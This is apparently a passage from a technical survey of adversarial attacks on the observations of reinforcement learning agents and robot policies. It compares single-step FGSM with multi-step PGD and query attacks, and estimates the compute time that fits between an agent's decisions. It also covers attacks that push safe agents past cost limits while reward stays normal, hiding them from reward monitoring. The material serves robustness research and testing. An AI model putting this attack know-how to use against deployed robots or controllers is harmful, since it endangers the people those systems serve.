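Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, object that the counterexample gives the attacker too much power. They assume that no perturbation within the budget changes which action is truly best. An agent with exact Q-values would then act correctly on every altered observation, so the ordinary optimal policy would also be the optimal robust policy. They report finding almost no states that break this assumption in tests with FGSM and PGD. Li,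 Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, extend the argument to agents that learn a policy directly.

On this view, agents fail because their networks estimate Q-values imperfectly. The 2024 paper constructs a task in which the average error of these estimates can be arbitrarily small and the agent picks a wrong action in only a tiny fraction of states, yet almost every state is within the perturbation budget of one of them. Ordinary training reduces the average error, which does not prevent this.

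The assumption is plausible for faint changes to a Pong image, which leave the ball visible where it was, but less plausible when the observation is a position reading. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that had to reach a target on a grid while avoiding traps. The agent stored its policy in an exact table, so no network error was possible. The attacker made it run into a trap repeatedly by shifting its observed position by one square, because the best move can differ between neighbouring squares. A better network would not have helped, though a policy that remembers past observations can help.

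Without an optimal policy to aim for, a designer may still want a limit on the damage. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proves one:

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - V_{\pi,\nu^*}(s)\big] \;\le\; 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}\; \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

The left side is the largest loss of value that the best attacker $\nu^*$ can cause, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures how far a perturbation shifts the action probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.

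With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor multiplying the distance is 19,802, but no policy's value can exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. A perturbation either changes a DQN agent's action or leaves it the same, so for such an agent the bound guarantees only that an attacker who cannot change any action does no harm. The bound has mainly served to motivate a training penalty on the distance.

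### Changing actions, lowering value or raising a safety cost

Attackers can rarely compute an attack's effect on the whole episode, so they optimise a substitute. The same paper compares several such substitutes on PPO agents that control simulated robots.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack is designed to find the observation that changes the agent's action the most. A single gradient step from the true observation cannot do this, because the action difference is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. The attack has to add random noise first and then take several steps.

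Another attack looks for an observation to which the agent's value function assigns a very low value. This objective is flawed, because the agent may still respond to that observation with a good action. The Robust Sarsa attack instead tries to lower the Q-value of the action the agent takes, as estimated by a critic that the attacker trains beforehand.

| Average return over 50 episodes | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
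|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Make the observation look hopeless | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| Change the action most (MAD) | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Lower the Q-value of the action taken (Robust Sarsa) | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the attack that changed the action most did no more damage than random noise, while an attack that lowered the Q-value cut the return by 80%. On Humanoid, the two attacks did about equal damage. So how much an attack changes the action is an unreliable guide to how much damage it does.

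For some systems, even the return is the wrong target. A self-driving car might earn reward for reaching its destination quickly, subject to a limit on collisions. An attack that lowers the reward may merely make it slow. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study agents that maximise reward while keeping an expected safety cost below a threshold. They propose two objectives:

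$$\text{max-cost:}\ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)}\, Q_c(s,a), \qquad \text{max-reward:}\ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)}\, Q_r(s,a),$$

where $Q_c$ and $Q_r$ are the expected future cost and reward.

An attacker can make a safe agent break its safety limit by leading it to earn more reward. An optimal safe agent already earns the most it can within the limit, so if the attacker makes it earn more, it must be breaking the limit. Anyone who monitors only the reward will see nothing wrong.

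This guarantee holds for optimal agents, but trained agents are not optimal. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) compared the objectives on a simulated manipulation task for six cooperating agents. In one case, the max-reward attack on a single agent raised the team's reward from 619 to 636 and caused no safety cost.

Zhu and colleagues also propose their own method, MinMax. Unattacked agents may compensate for the mistakes of the attacked ones, so MinMax chooses harmful actions for the attacked agents assuming the others will compensate as well as they can. It then searches for observations that produce those actions. One version uses the cost critic and the other uses the reward critic. The table gives the average safety cost for teams trained with four algorithms when three of the six agents are under attack.

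| Objective | MAPPO-Lag | WCMASAC | MACPO | HASAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 7.2 | 66.1 | 26.9 |
| Random noise | 0.0 | 8.1 | 128.8 | 46.9 |
| Change the action (MAD) | 0.0 | 16.2 | 97.6 | 39.7 |
| Max-cost | 18.6 | 20.8 | 122.6 | 42.2 |
| Max-reward | 9.4 | 15.8 | 117.9 | 46.7 |
| MinMax, cost critic | 21.4 | 26.3 | 129.8 | 46.8 |
| MinMax, reward critic | 12.9 | 23.6 | 122.5 | 50.1 |

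On the first two teams, attacks aimed at raising the safety cost clearly worked better. Changing the actions as much as possible caused no safety cost at all for MAPPO-Lag. On the other two teams, random noise did about as much harm as the best attacks. The MACPO costs have standard deviations of about 40, so differences of a few points there mean little.

The attacks differed more consistently in their effect on reward. Random noise lowered it from 526 to 497 for MACPO and from 543 to 502 for HASAC-Lag, while all four critic-guided attacks kept it above its normal level. For these two teams, using the critics did more to hide the attack than to increase the damage.

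The critic-guided attacks took about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per step, or six to ten times the decision interval in Pong.

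## How much computation fits between two decisions

An attack that takes half a second per step comes too late for a live game of Pong. A single gradient of a small network takes far less time, so the attacker may be able to compute several. Tekgul and colleagues define the time available as

$$T_{\max} = \frac{1}{\text{frame rate}} - \text{response time}.$$

The response time is how long the agent takes to run its network and carry out the chosen action. An attacker who takes longer than $T_{\max}$ has to stop or delay the environment, which is considered infeasible in practice.

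### Measured limits for Pong and simulated robots

Pong produces a new frame every 16.7 milliseconds (ms). The DQN agent used less than half a millisecond of this, which left the attacker 16.3 ms. The table gives the attacker's time limit for five agents and the time one FGSM step took on an NVIDIA Quadro P5000, an older workstation graphics card.

| Agent | Time available (ms) | One FGSM step (ms) | Steps that fit |
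|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 | 1.3 | 12 |
| Pong, PPO | 15.7 | 2.1 | 7 |
| Pong, A2C | 15.7 | 2.1 | 7 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 | 0.31 | 25 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 | 0.35 | 22 |

Tekgul and colleagues timed only single steps. The last column is calculated by division, rounded down, and assumes that each further step takes as long as the first. On that assumption, the attacker has time for at least seven steps in every case. The measurements also contradict the same paper's statement, in its review of earlier work, that attacks computing a new perturbation for every observation, including FGSM, cannot run in real time.

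Better software would probably allow more steps. The Atari network needs about 9.3 million multiplications for a forward pass and roughly as many to carry the gradient back to the input. A graphics card that performs trillions of operations a second could finish this in well under a tenth of a millisecond. A typical robot-control network with two layers of 64 units needs only about 5,000, yet FGSM ran only four times faster on Walker2d than on Pong. Most of the measured time is therefore probably fixed overhead, such as starting each operation on the card. An attacker could reduce this overhead by compiling the attack into a single program.

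Slower hardware has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker has no graphics card, and one step against the Pong agent takes 6 ms on an ordinary processor while twenty take 94 ms, or 4.7 ms each. Only two or three steps then fit into 16.3 ms, so this attacker is close to being limited to a single step.

### Frame interval and decision interval

These Atari agents acted only on every fourth frame, so their decisions were 66.7 ms apart, longer than the time between frames used for the limits above. Subtracting the agent's response time leaves about 66 ms, enough for about 50 steps against the DQN agent and 30 against the PPO agent on the graphics card, or 11 to 14 on the processor.

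An attacker that must not delay the agent's actions has to finish before the next frame, while one that can delay them has until the next decision. The newest frame arrives just before the agent uses it, so any time the attacker spends on that frame postpones the agent's action. If the attacker finishes before the next frame, the game still receives the action on time. If the attacker takes 60 ms, it keeps up with every decision, but each new action starts about three frames late, and the agent repeats its old one in the meantime.

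The lag may make the agent play worse, which suits an attacker who only wants it to lose, but a defender could notice it. An attack that adds no delay must therefore finish within the frame interval, while one that only has to keep up with the agent's decisions can take the whole decision interval. An attacker could gain some time by starting on the previous frame, which looks much the same, and correcting the result when the new one arrives.

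### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who doesn't know the network's weights may have to estimate the gradient by finite differences. As described earlier, this takes two queries per input, or 56,448 for a Pong observation. The DQN agent took about 0.4 ms to respond, so if it answered one query at a time, fewer than 200 queries would fit between two decisions, and a single gradient estimate would take more than 20 seconds, or over 300 decision intervals.

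Xiao and colleagues reduce the number of queries by using the fact that large gradients tend to cluster in parts of an image. Their method estimates the gradient at randomly chosen pixels, keeps those where it is large, and then tests their neighbours. In a driving simulator, it used about 1,200 queries per image after 10 rounds and about 6,000 after 100. Plain finite differences need 14,112 for an 84 by 84 image. The attacks did similar damage, but even 1,200 queries would take about half a second at the Pong agent's speed.

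Xiao and colleagues classify both this version of the finite-difference attack and the basic one as too slow for real time, along with the Carlini–Wagner attack. They classify FGSM as real-time, whether the attacker computes it on the agent's own network or on a substitute. But they also write in their discussion that finite differences can be faster than FGSM because they avoid backpropagation. The classification is more plausible, because finite differences replace one backward pass with thousands of queries.

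Their definition of real time doesn't specify a frame rate or hardware. Their list omits PGD, so it leaves out the range between one gradient and the thousands that Carlini–Wagner needs. The table below covers some of this range for the Pong DQN agent, again assuming that time grows in proportion to steps or queries.

| Attack | Estimated time | Fits within a frame | Fits within a decision interval |
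|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.3 ms | yes | yes |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13 ms | yes | yes |
| PGD, 40 steps | 52 ms | no | yes |
| PGD, 100 steps | 130 ms | no | no |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20,000 steps | 26 s | no | no |
| Finite differences, 56,448 queries | over 20 s | no | no |

An attack described as "real-time" can also need a long preparation. Xiao and colleagues use the term for an attack that averages gradients over the first frames of an episode and then reuses the result. Reusing the result is fast enough, but Tekgul and colleagues timed the preparation at 5 to 7 seconds in Pong and estimated that the attacker would miss 102 decisions on average during it.

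An attacker willing to accept a much rougher estimate needs far fewer queries. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, attack world-action models, robot controllers that learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. They add a random pattern $u$ to the perturbation $\delta$, subtract the same pattern, and compare how far each version moves the robot's planned actions from the original plan. If $J$ measures that distance and $c$ is a small number, the estimate is

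$$\hat g = \frac{J(\delta + c\,u) - J(\delta - c\,u)}{2c}\; u.$$

Each update takes two queries, however many pixels the image has. The default attack makes eight updates and one reference query, or 17 queries in all. At 0.4 ms each, they would take about 7 ms and fit within one Pong frame.

The rough estimate is much less effective than a true gradient. Li, Yang and Wang tested their attack in simulation on two models that predict both images and actions.

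| Share of tasks completed | Joint model | IDM model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Random noise | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Query attack | 61.5% | 66.1% |
| Attack with full gradients | 49.2% | 52.8% |

Random noise within the same budget caused a drop almost three quarters as large as the query attack did. So a time limit of a few milliseconds rules out an accurate gradient estimate on a Pong-sized observation, but some query attacks are still possible.

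### Rewinding, trial queries and stored frames

Tekgul and colleagues raise an obstacle to iterative attacks that a faster computer would not remove. They argue that these attacks are unrealistic because the attacker has to try several altered observations on the agent and reset the environment between attempts.

This objection applies to an attacker who tests perturbations by watching what happens next, but not to one who runs PGD on a copy of the network. This attacker can refine the perturbation for as many steps as time allows and send the agent only the final version, so the environment needs no reset.

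*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* offers a practical counterexample, although its attacker has no access to the agent's weights and never queries the agent during the search. In the main experiments, the attack takes 25 gradient steps at every control step. The gradient runs through three small networks that the attacker has trained:

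- a substitute for the agent, which predicts its action;
- a model of the environment, which predicts the next observation;
- a network that scores how unlike safe behaviour that observation is.

The researchers also ran the method on a small wheeled robot, with the controller and the attack on the same workstation. The attack made the robot leave its indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, while random perturbations of the same size did so in none of five runs.

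The paper gives no computing times, so we can't tell how close the attack came to the time limit. The attacker also had an easier target than raw video. It altered 130 numbers, 128 of which were a compressed encoding of the camera image, so it never had to compute a gradient through the image encoder. Altering those numbers requires access to the software between the camera and the controller.

For an agent that stacks frames, access to its memory can matter more than time, because FGSM also changes the frames that the agent has already stored. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, assume that the attacker cannot do this and alter only the newest frame:

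$$\hat S_t = (s_t + \delta_t,\ s_{t-1},\ \dots,\ s_{t-n}).$$

In Pong, the attacker then controls a quarter of the inputs. In the earlier invented example, FGSM shifted the gap between two Q-values by 0.28, enough to overcome a lead of 0.2. Altering only one frame would shift the gap by about 0.07 if the gradients were equally large in all four frames, so the agent would keep its original action. To change that action, the attacker would need almost three times the perturbation budget.

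An attacker who alters every frame as it arrives does better than this, because the stored frames then also contain perturbations, although the attacker computed those for earlier observations and cannot revise them. Zhao and colleagues found that their attack often lowered scores only slightly more than random noise did. Being limited to the newest frame may be one reason, but they also didn't know the agent's network, training method or environment, and the experiment cannot show how much each limitation mattered.

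Many robot controllers use a single observation, so FGSM has no older frames to rewrite and the attacker doesn't need access to the agent's memory. Tekgul and colleagues repeat their warning about memory access for Walker2d and Humanoid, even though the agents in both tasks observe only the current state.

### Reasons for choosing a single step

Researchers who study attacks in a simulator have no deadline, but the computing time adds up over every decision in every episode. In a Pong game of 1,250 frames, attacking every frame with FGSM at 1.3 ms each takes less than two seconds, while the Carlini–Wagner attack with 20,000 steps takes about nine hours.

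Huang and colleagues tested up to 36 agents with three norms and played ten games for each result, which makes up to 1,080 games per perturbation budget. If every game were as long as that one, FGSM would need about half an hour per budget on Tekgul and colleagues' hardware, and the Carlini–Wagner attack would need more than a year.

Researchers' stated reasons for using FGSM fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues chose it because it needs little computation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) attacked an agent that commands troops in the strategy game StarCraft II. They preferred FGSM to PGD and Carlini–Wagner "because of its lower computational cost". Neither group gives a deadline as the reason.

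Tekgul and colleagues take deadlines into account, and they chose FGSM as a baseline because it was the fastest existing method and effective against agents. This was sensible, since a slower baseline would have made their own precomputed attacks look better by comparison. They did not time PGD, so their choice is not evidence that PGD would have missed the deadline. Zhao and colleagues also mention real time, but they are discussing the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses many iterations. That attack is about 1,600 times too slow in Pong, which is little evidence about whether five or ten steps would fit.

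Researchers can run many more steps when the networks are small. The study of demonstration-guided attacks used a 100-step version of PGD for comparison. For each agent and budget, the study ran 50 episodes of up to 300 decisions on the simulated robots, which required computing up to 1.5 million gradients.

### Large robot policies

The balance changes with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They often have billions of weights. Many learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, but they run in the same loop of observation and action, so an attacker faces the same deadline.

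*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacks the model OpenVLA in simulation. One gradient step takes about 60 ms, nearly fifty times as long as a step against the Pong DQN agent, even though it runs on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics card far more powerful than the one in the Pong experiments. The attack computes a gradient only through the part of the model that processes the image, and tries to make that part's output as different as possible from the original. Computing the gradient through the large language model that follows as well would take even longer.

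With a budget of 4/255 of the pixel range, four steps raised the share of failed tasks from 23.5% to 90.7%, and six steps raised it to 100%. Four to six steps take 240 to 360 ms per image. Zhang, Tao and colleagues call this fast in comparison with an attack that needs about 15 hours of preparation, but they don't compare it with a robot's control rate. At five decisions a second, at most three steps would fit between decisions, even before subtracting the model's response time.

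In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed attacks on a physical surgical robot. The robot used three policies to remove pieces of foam from one soft tissue model and push a needle through another. PGD took about a tenth of a second per image against ACT and several seconds against the other two policies. They report the time for the whole attack but not the number of steps, so the time for a single gradient is unknown.

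| Attack | Policy | Time per image or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed perturbation | ACT, π0 and Diffusion Policy | 0.1 ms |
| Trained generator | ACT, π0 and Diffusion Policy | 4–20 ms |
| PGD | ACT | 84–111 ms |
| ADVLA, 4–6 steps | OpenVLA | 240–360 ms |
| Query attack, 1 query | two world-action models | 2.6–2.8 s |
| PGD | π0 | 3.1–3.3 s |
| PGD | Diffusion Policy | 4.6–5.3 s |
| Query attack, 32 queries | two world-action models | 29–31 s |

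The time an attack takes depends on how a model produces an action as well as on how many weights it has. Jin and colleagues say that PGD takes longer on larger models, but attacking Diffusion Policy took longer than attacking π0, a far larger vision-language-action model. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and turns them into an action through many passes of its network, and an attacker who wants the exact gradient has to work back through all of them.

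The times for the query attack are upper estimates, because Li, Yang and Wang ran a prototype that also collected extensive statistics. For safety reasons, they did not try the attack on a physical robot, and their simulator paused until each result was ready.

Jin and colleagues' robot also kept working, though more slowly, while PGD ran. When the PGD attacks were meant to disrupt the robot, it failed every trial with all three policies. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings from the operator's console and pressed a key when something looked wrong. They noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.2 seconds for the trained generator and 6.3 seconds for the fixed perturbation. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the video visibly slowing down.

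Missing the deadline therefore made the attack easier to detect, but it still did harm. The delay itself may have caused some of that harm. The experiment did not include a delayed, unaltered video, so it cannot show how much.

Large policies leave the attacker less time for another reason. A gradient requires a forward pass and a backward pass, so it normally takes longer than the agent's response, which requires only a forward pass. If the robot starts computing a new action as soon as the last computation ends, even a single gradient step slows it down. Many of these policies output a series of actions at once, which gives the attacker more time. A robot that carries out ten actions at twenty per second needs a new series only every half second.

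Attackers can also compute the perturbation before the attack begins. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) optimises one perturbation for each model and pair of tasks, then applies it unchanged every time the robot queries its policy.

### When only one step fits

Let $T$ be the time between decisions, or between frames if the attacker must not cause a delay. Let $r$ be the agent's response time and $g$ the time the attacker needs for one gradient step. The number of steps that fit is

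$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{T - r}{g} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Exactly one step fits when $g \le T - r < 2g$.

In the Pong experiments, a gradient step took roughly two to four times as long as the agent's response. If $g = 3r$, exactly one step fits only when the response takes between a seventh and a quarter of the interval between decisions. The Pong DQN agent's response took about 2% of the time between frames, so a dozen steps fit. An attacker with slower hardware than the agent has a larger $g$ and can be limited to one step even when the response takes a smaller share of the interval.

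An attacker is therefore limited to a single step when there is time to compute one gradient between decisions but not two. This can happen when the agent's network is large for its control rate or the attacker's hardware is slow. The attack on OpenVLA takes 60 ms per step, so it is limited to one step if the attacker has at least 60 ms but less than 120 ms. With less than 60 ms, even FGSM is too slow, and the attacker has to delay the robot or prepare the perturbation in advance.

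## What an attacker or tester gains from more gradient steps

Against many undefended agents, a single gradient step already ruins the return, so an attacker with time for ten or twenty steps can do little more damage. Extra steps matter more when training has made the agent resistant to perturbations, or when the attacker wants the agent to take one particular action.

### When a single step goes wrong

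FGSM measures the gradient at the original observation and assumes that it stays the same all the way to the edge of the budget. The assumption fails when the loss surface curves. In an invented example with two inputs, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the changes to them as fractions of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

$$J = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_1 x_2.$$

The gradient at the original observation is (1, 0.1), so FGSM raises both $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the full budget and reaches a loss of 0.6. But once $x_1$ passes 0.2, raising $x_2$ lowers the loss. The best perturbation raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, for a loss of 1.4. If the agent changes its action when the loss exceeds 1, FGSM fails even though a successful perturbation exists.

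PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget also starts by raising both inputs. At the second step, the gradient for $x_2$ has turned negative, so PGD starts lowering $x_2$. After four steps the loss is 1.2, enough to change the action, and after six it is 1.4.

Some defences train the network to keep its output steady around each observation, which leaves a gradient close to zero there. The signs of the gradient's entries may then depend on tiny irregularities in the network. FGSM ignores the gradient's size, so it still uses its whole perturbation budget in the direction those signs give. An attacker who takes small steps may reach a point where the loss has a clear slope and follow it from there.

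Targeted attacks are harder for a single step because the target action has to beat every alternative. To make a DQN agent choose action $a_t$, the attacker lowers $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s)$, whose gradient is

$$\sum_{a \ne a_t} \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla_s\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_t)\big].$$

If the agent strongly prefers one action at the start, that action has nearly all the weight. FGSM therefore raises the target action above the preferred one and almost ignores the rest, so a third action may end up ranked highest. PGD recomputes the weights at every step, so it can start pushing the third action down as soon as that action ranks highest.

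### One step and ten against undefended agents

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) tests several attacks on Atari agents with both FGSM and ten-step PGD. One attack uses the loss of Huang and colleagues, which makes the agent's preferred action less likely. Another, a targeted attack, trains a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturbs each observation to make the victim act like that policy. The table gives average returns for DQN agents over five episodes, with an L2 budget that differed between games.

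| Attack on DQN | Qbert | Pong | Space Invaders | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,402 | 20.5 | 509 | 2,252 |
| Away from the preferred action, 1 step | 275 | −20.6 | 80 | 189 |
| Away from the preferred action, 10 steps | 210 | −21.0 | 172 | 211 |
| Towards the harmful policy, 1 step | 194 | −21.0 | 47 | 308 |
| Towards the harmful policy, 10 steps | 14 | −21.0 | 0 | 7 |

The extra steps made little difference to the untargeted attack or reduced its damage. Ten steps probably raised the loss further, but the action that replaces the agent's preferred one may be harmless. Extra steps made the targeted attack much more effective in every game except Pong, where the agent already lost every point.

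More gradient steps do not strengthen the attack against every agent. Against an A2C agent playing Qbert, the targeted attack left a return of 47 with one step and 301 with ten, and the untargeted attack was also weaker with ten steps. Each result covers only five episodes, so small differences mean little. The difference between one and ten steps is almost three times the larger standard deviation for the targeted attack, but only 1.3 times for the untargeted attack. A tester who wants the worst case should therefore run both attacks and keep the lower return.

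### The ACADIA study

*ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, 2022) has the clearest case of a defended agent that looks safe under FGSM. It tested DQN agents on the Atari games Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner, and PPO agents on a simulated walking robot. The attacker had full access to the trained network and attacked every step of each episode, with a per-input budget of 8/255. The paper repeated each experiment 100 times.

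The ACADIA paper compared FGSM with PGD and other iterative attacks, mostly with 20 steps of 2/255 each. It also proposed three variants that all start with a small random step. iACADIA then takes ordinary gradient steps, miACADIA adds momentum so that earlier gradients keep influencing the direction, and aiACADIA also adapts the step size.

Some of the DQN agents were trained with RADIAL, a defence from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). RADIAL penalises the network when a perturbation could make a much worse action look best. The table gives the return under untargeted attacks, with the attack success rate in brackets.

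| Game and agent | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, undefended | −21 (85%) | −21 (100%) |
| Pong, RADIAL | +20.7 (28%) | −20.9 (99%) |
| BankHeist, undefended | 0 (100%) | 6 (100%) |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 0 (47%) | 2.3 (99%) |
| RoadRunner, undefended | 100 (79%) | 200 (99%) |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL | 247 (91%) | 17 (99%) |

For an undefended Pong agent, the choice of attack makes no difference to the return. An agent trained with RADIAL wins almost every point under FGSM but loses almost every point under PGD. Anyone who tested it only with FGSM would have concluded that the defence worked perfectly at this budget.

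BankHeist is an exception, because FGSM alone reduced the defended agent's return to zero. In RoadRunner, the defended agent scored 44,495 without an attack in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, so its return of 247 under FGSM was also very low. A single-step test was therefore misleading in one of the three games. FGSM was also about as damaging as PGD against the walking robot, with or without a defence.

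The new attacks improved on PGD mainly in forcing the agent to take the attacker's chosen action. Against the defended BankHeist agent, miACADIA forced that action on 90% of steps and PGD on 78%. The agent's return was similar under the two attacks, at 3 and 4, because PGD had already brought it close to zero.

### The budget behind the result

Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Atari agents to withstand attacks with a budget of 1/255, and Ali and colleagues attacked them with eight times that budget. The result does not contradict the original claims. In Oikarinen and colleagues' own tests, the defended DQN agent kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong under ten-step PGD with budgets up to 5/255. In BankHeist, it scored 1,183 at 5/255, compared with its usual 1,350.

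The defence therefore seems to fail between 5/255 and 8/255. Ali and colleagues also took twice as many steps, though, so the larger budget may not be the only cause. They report no results at 1/255, and Oikarinen and colleagues did not test FGSM, so neither study shows whether the two attacks would give different results within the budget the defence was built for.

FGSM may have failed in Pong because the attack budget was larger than the training budget. Training flattened the network's response within 1/255 of each observation. FGSM picks its direction at the center of this flat region and then moves 8/255, far past the edge. PGD's first step of 2/255 takes it outside the region, and its remaining steps can follow gradients that training did not control.

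The walking-robot results are harder to reconcile. Oikarinen and colleagues report that their defended agent kept a return of 5,108 under the MAD attack with a budget of 0.0375. Ali and colleagues report a return of −49 for a RADIAL agent under plain FGSM with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The two groups may have scaled observations differently or used different agents, so this comparison is weak evidence about the defence.

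### Is 140 milliseconds realistic?

Ali and colleagues assumed that the attacker has only an ordinary processor, and they ran the Atari experiments on two processor cores of a cloud service. They conclude that their attacks suit time-sensitive applications because each perturbation takes less than 140 ms, "which is a realistic time", but they do not compare this with any agent's control rate. Oikarinen and colleagues' agents act on every fourth frame, or every 66.7 ms in Pong.

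| Untargeted attack on Pong DQN | Steps | Time (ms) | Decision intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20 | 21 | 0.3 |
| iACADIA | 20 | 82 | 1.2 |
| PGD | 20 | 94 | 1.4 |
| miACADIA | 20 | 126 | 1.9 |
| aiACADIA | 20 | 138 | 2.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1,000 | 716 | 10.7 |

Of the 20-step attacks, only Carlini–Wagner would finish before the next decision at normal game speed on this hardware. An attacker could use the others against an agent that makes at most seven decisions a second, after allowing for the agent's own response time. An attack time of 140 ms is therefore realistic against some slow controllers, but not in the game where Ali and colleagues measured it.

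The same measurements suggest that a better program could run PGD much faster. Carlini–Wagner took about 1 ms per step and PGD almost 5 ms, although both compute a gradient through the agent's network at each step. Most of PGD's time was therefore probably overhead. Without it, 20 steps might take about 20 ms even on this processor, which would fit comfortably between two decisions.

### Changed actions and lost return

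In the ACADIA results, an attack's success rate is a poor predictor of how much reward the agent loses. FGSM changed the defended agent's action on 28% of steps in Pong, where the agent lost almost no reward, and on 47% of steps in BankHeist, where it lost all of it.

An attack with a perfect success rate can also leave much of the return intact. Carlini–Wagner with 20 steps changed the undefended BankHeist agent's action every time, but the agent still had a return of 550, compared with 6 under PGD, which had the same success rate. Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the action, so it probably tends to push the agent into its second choice, which is often nearly as good.

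In targeted attacks on an undefended Pong agent, a higher success rate did not mean a lower return. Ali and colleagues chose the target actions at random. FGSM forced the target action on 35% of time steps and PGD on 100%, but the agent lost about equally badly, with returns of −20.7 and −20.6. In this test, PGD's 19 extra gradient steps greatly helped an attacker who needs a specific movement, but not one who only wants the agent to lose.

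Carlini–Wagner's results against RADIAL need particular caution because Ali and colleagues ran this attack under the L2 norm and the others under a per-input limit, so the budgets are not comparable. Even with 1,000 steps, it changed only 3% of the defended Pong agent's actions, and they conclude that it performs poorly against defences. But in its standard form, the attack has no fixed budget and can keep enlarging the perturbation until it succeeds. The search therefore more likely stopped too early or weighted small perturbations too heavily than failed because no successful perturbation existed.

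### Step size

The size of the steps matters as well as their number. PGD with $K$ steps of size $\epsilon/K$ leaves part of the budget unused wherever an input reverses direction, which is why it reached only 1.2 after four steps in the two-input example.

Fischer, Mirman and colleagues (2019) already defined PGD this way in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, as $k$ FGSM steps of size $\epsilon/k$. Two benchmarks from 2026 use the same rule. They are RoAd-RL, by Mohan and colleagues, and *ARB4WM*, by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, which covers agents that learn an internal model of their environment. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) doubles the step size, and Ali and colleagues allow far more movement. The table compares the budget with the longest distance an input can travel, which is the number of steps times the step size.

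| Study | Steps | Longest path ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mohan and colleagues | 10 | 1 |
| *ARB4WM* | 10 | 1 |
| *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* | 10 | 2 |
| Ali and colleagues | 20 | 5 |

A "ten-step PGD" result in one paper can therefore come from a much weaker search than a ten-step result in another.

Mohan and colleagues nevertheless found that extra steps can make an attack much more damaging under the cautious rule. On a version of the spacecraft-landing task with continuous engine controls, they attacked an agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions. FGSM lowered its average return by 3%, and PGD lowered it by 41%. They attribute PGD's larger effect to the agent's smooth policy, which iterative attacks can exploit. In their highway-driving task, neither attack lowered any agent's return by more than about 3%, so that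 task provides little evidence about the value of extra steps.

ARB4WM tested four related agents on 20 simulated control tasks with single-step and ten-step attacks. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that multi-step attacks did especially large damage. But their summary scores average the two kinds of attack together, so they do not show how much the extra steps added.

The attacker's objective does affect the scores. Zhang, Tan and colleagues compared five objectives on 80 combinations of agent and task. Lowering the agent's estimate of its future reward did the most damage in 32, and making its choice of action more random did the most in 28. Pushing the action distribution away from the original, which is closer to what most tests do, did the most in only 12.

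### A better objective can matter more than more steps

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argue that ordinary PGD uses a poor objective for agents that choose actions at random from a distribution. It samples an action and tries to move away from that sample, although the agent may have many nearby actions that work equally well. Their attack, DAPGD, instead compares the agent's whole action distribution before and after the perturbation. It maximises the Bhattacharyya distance,

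$$D = -\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid s+\eta)\,\pi(a \mid s)}\; da,$$

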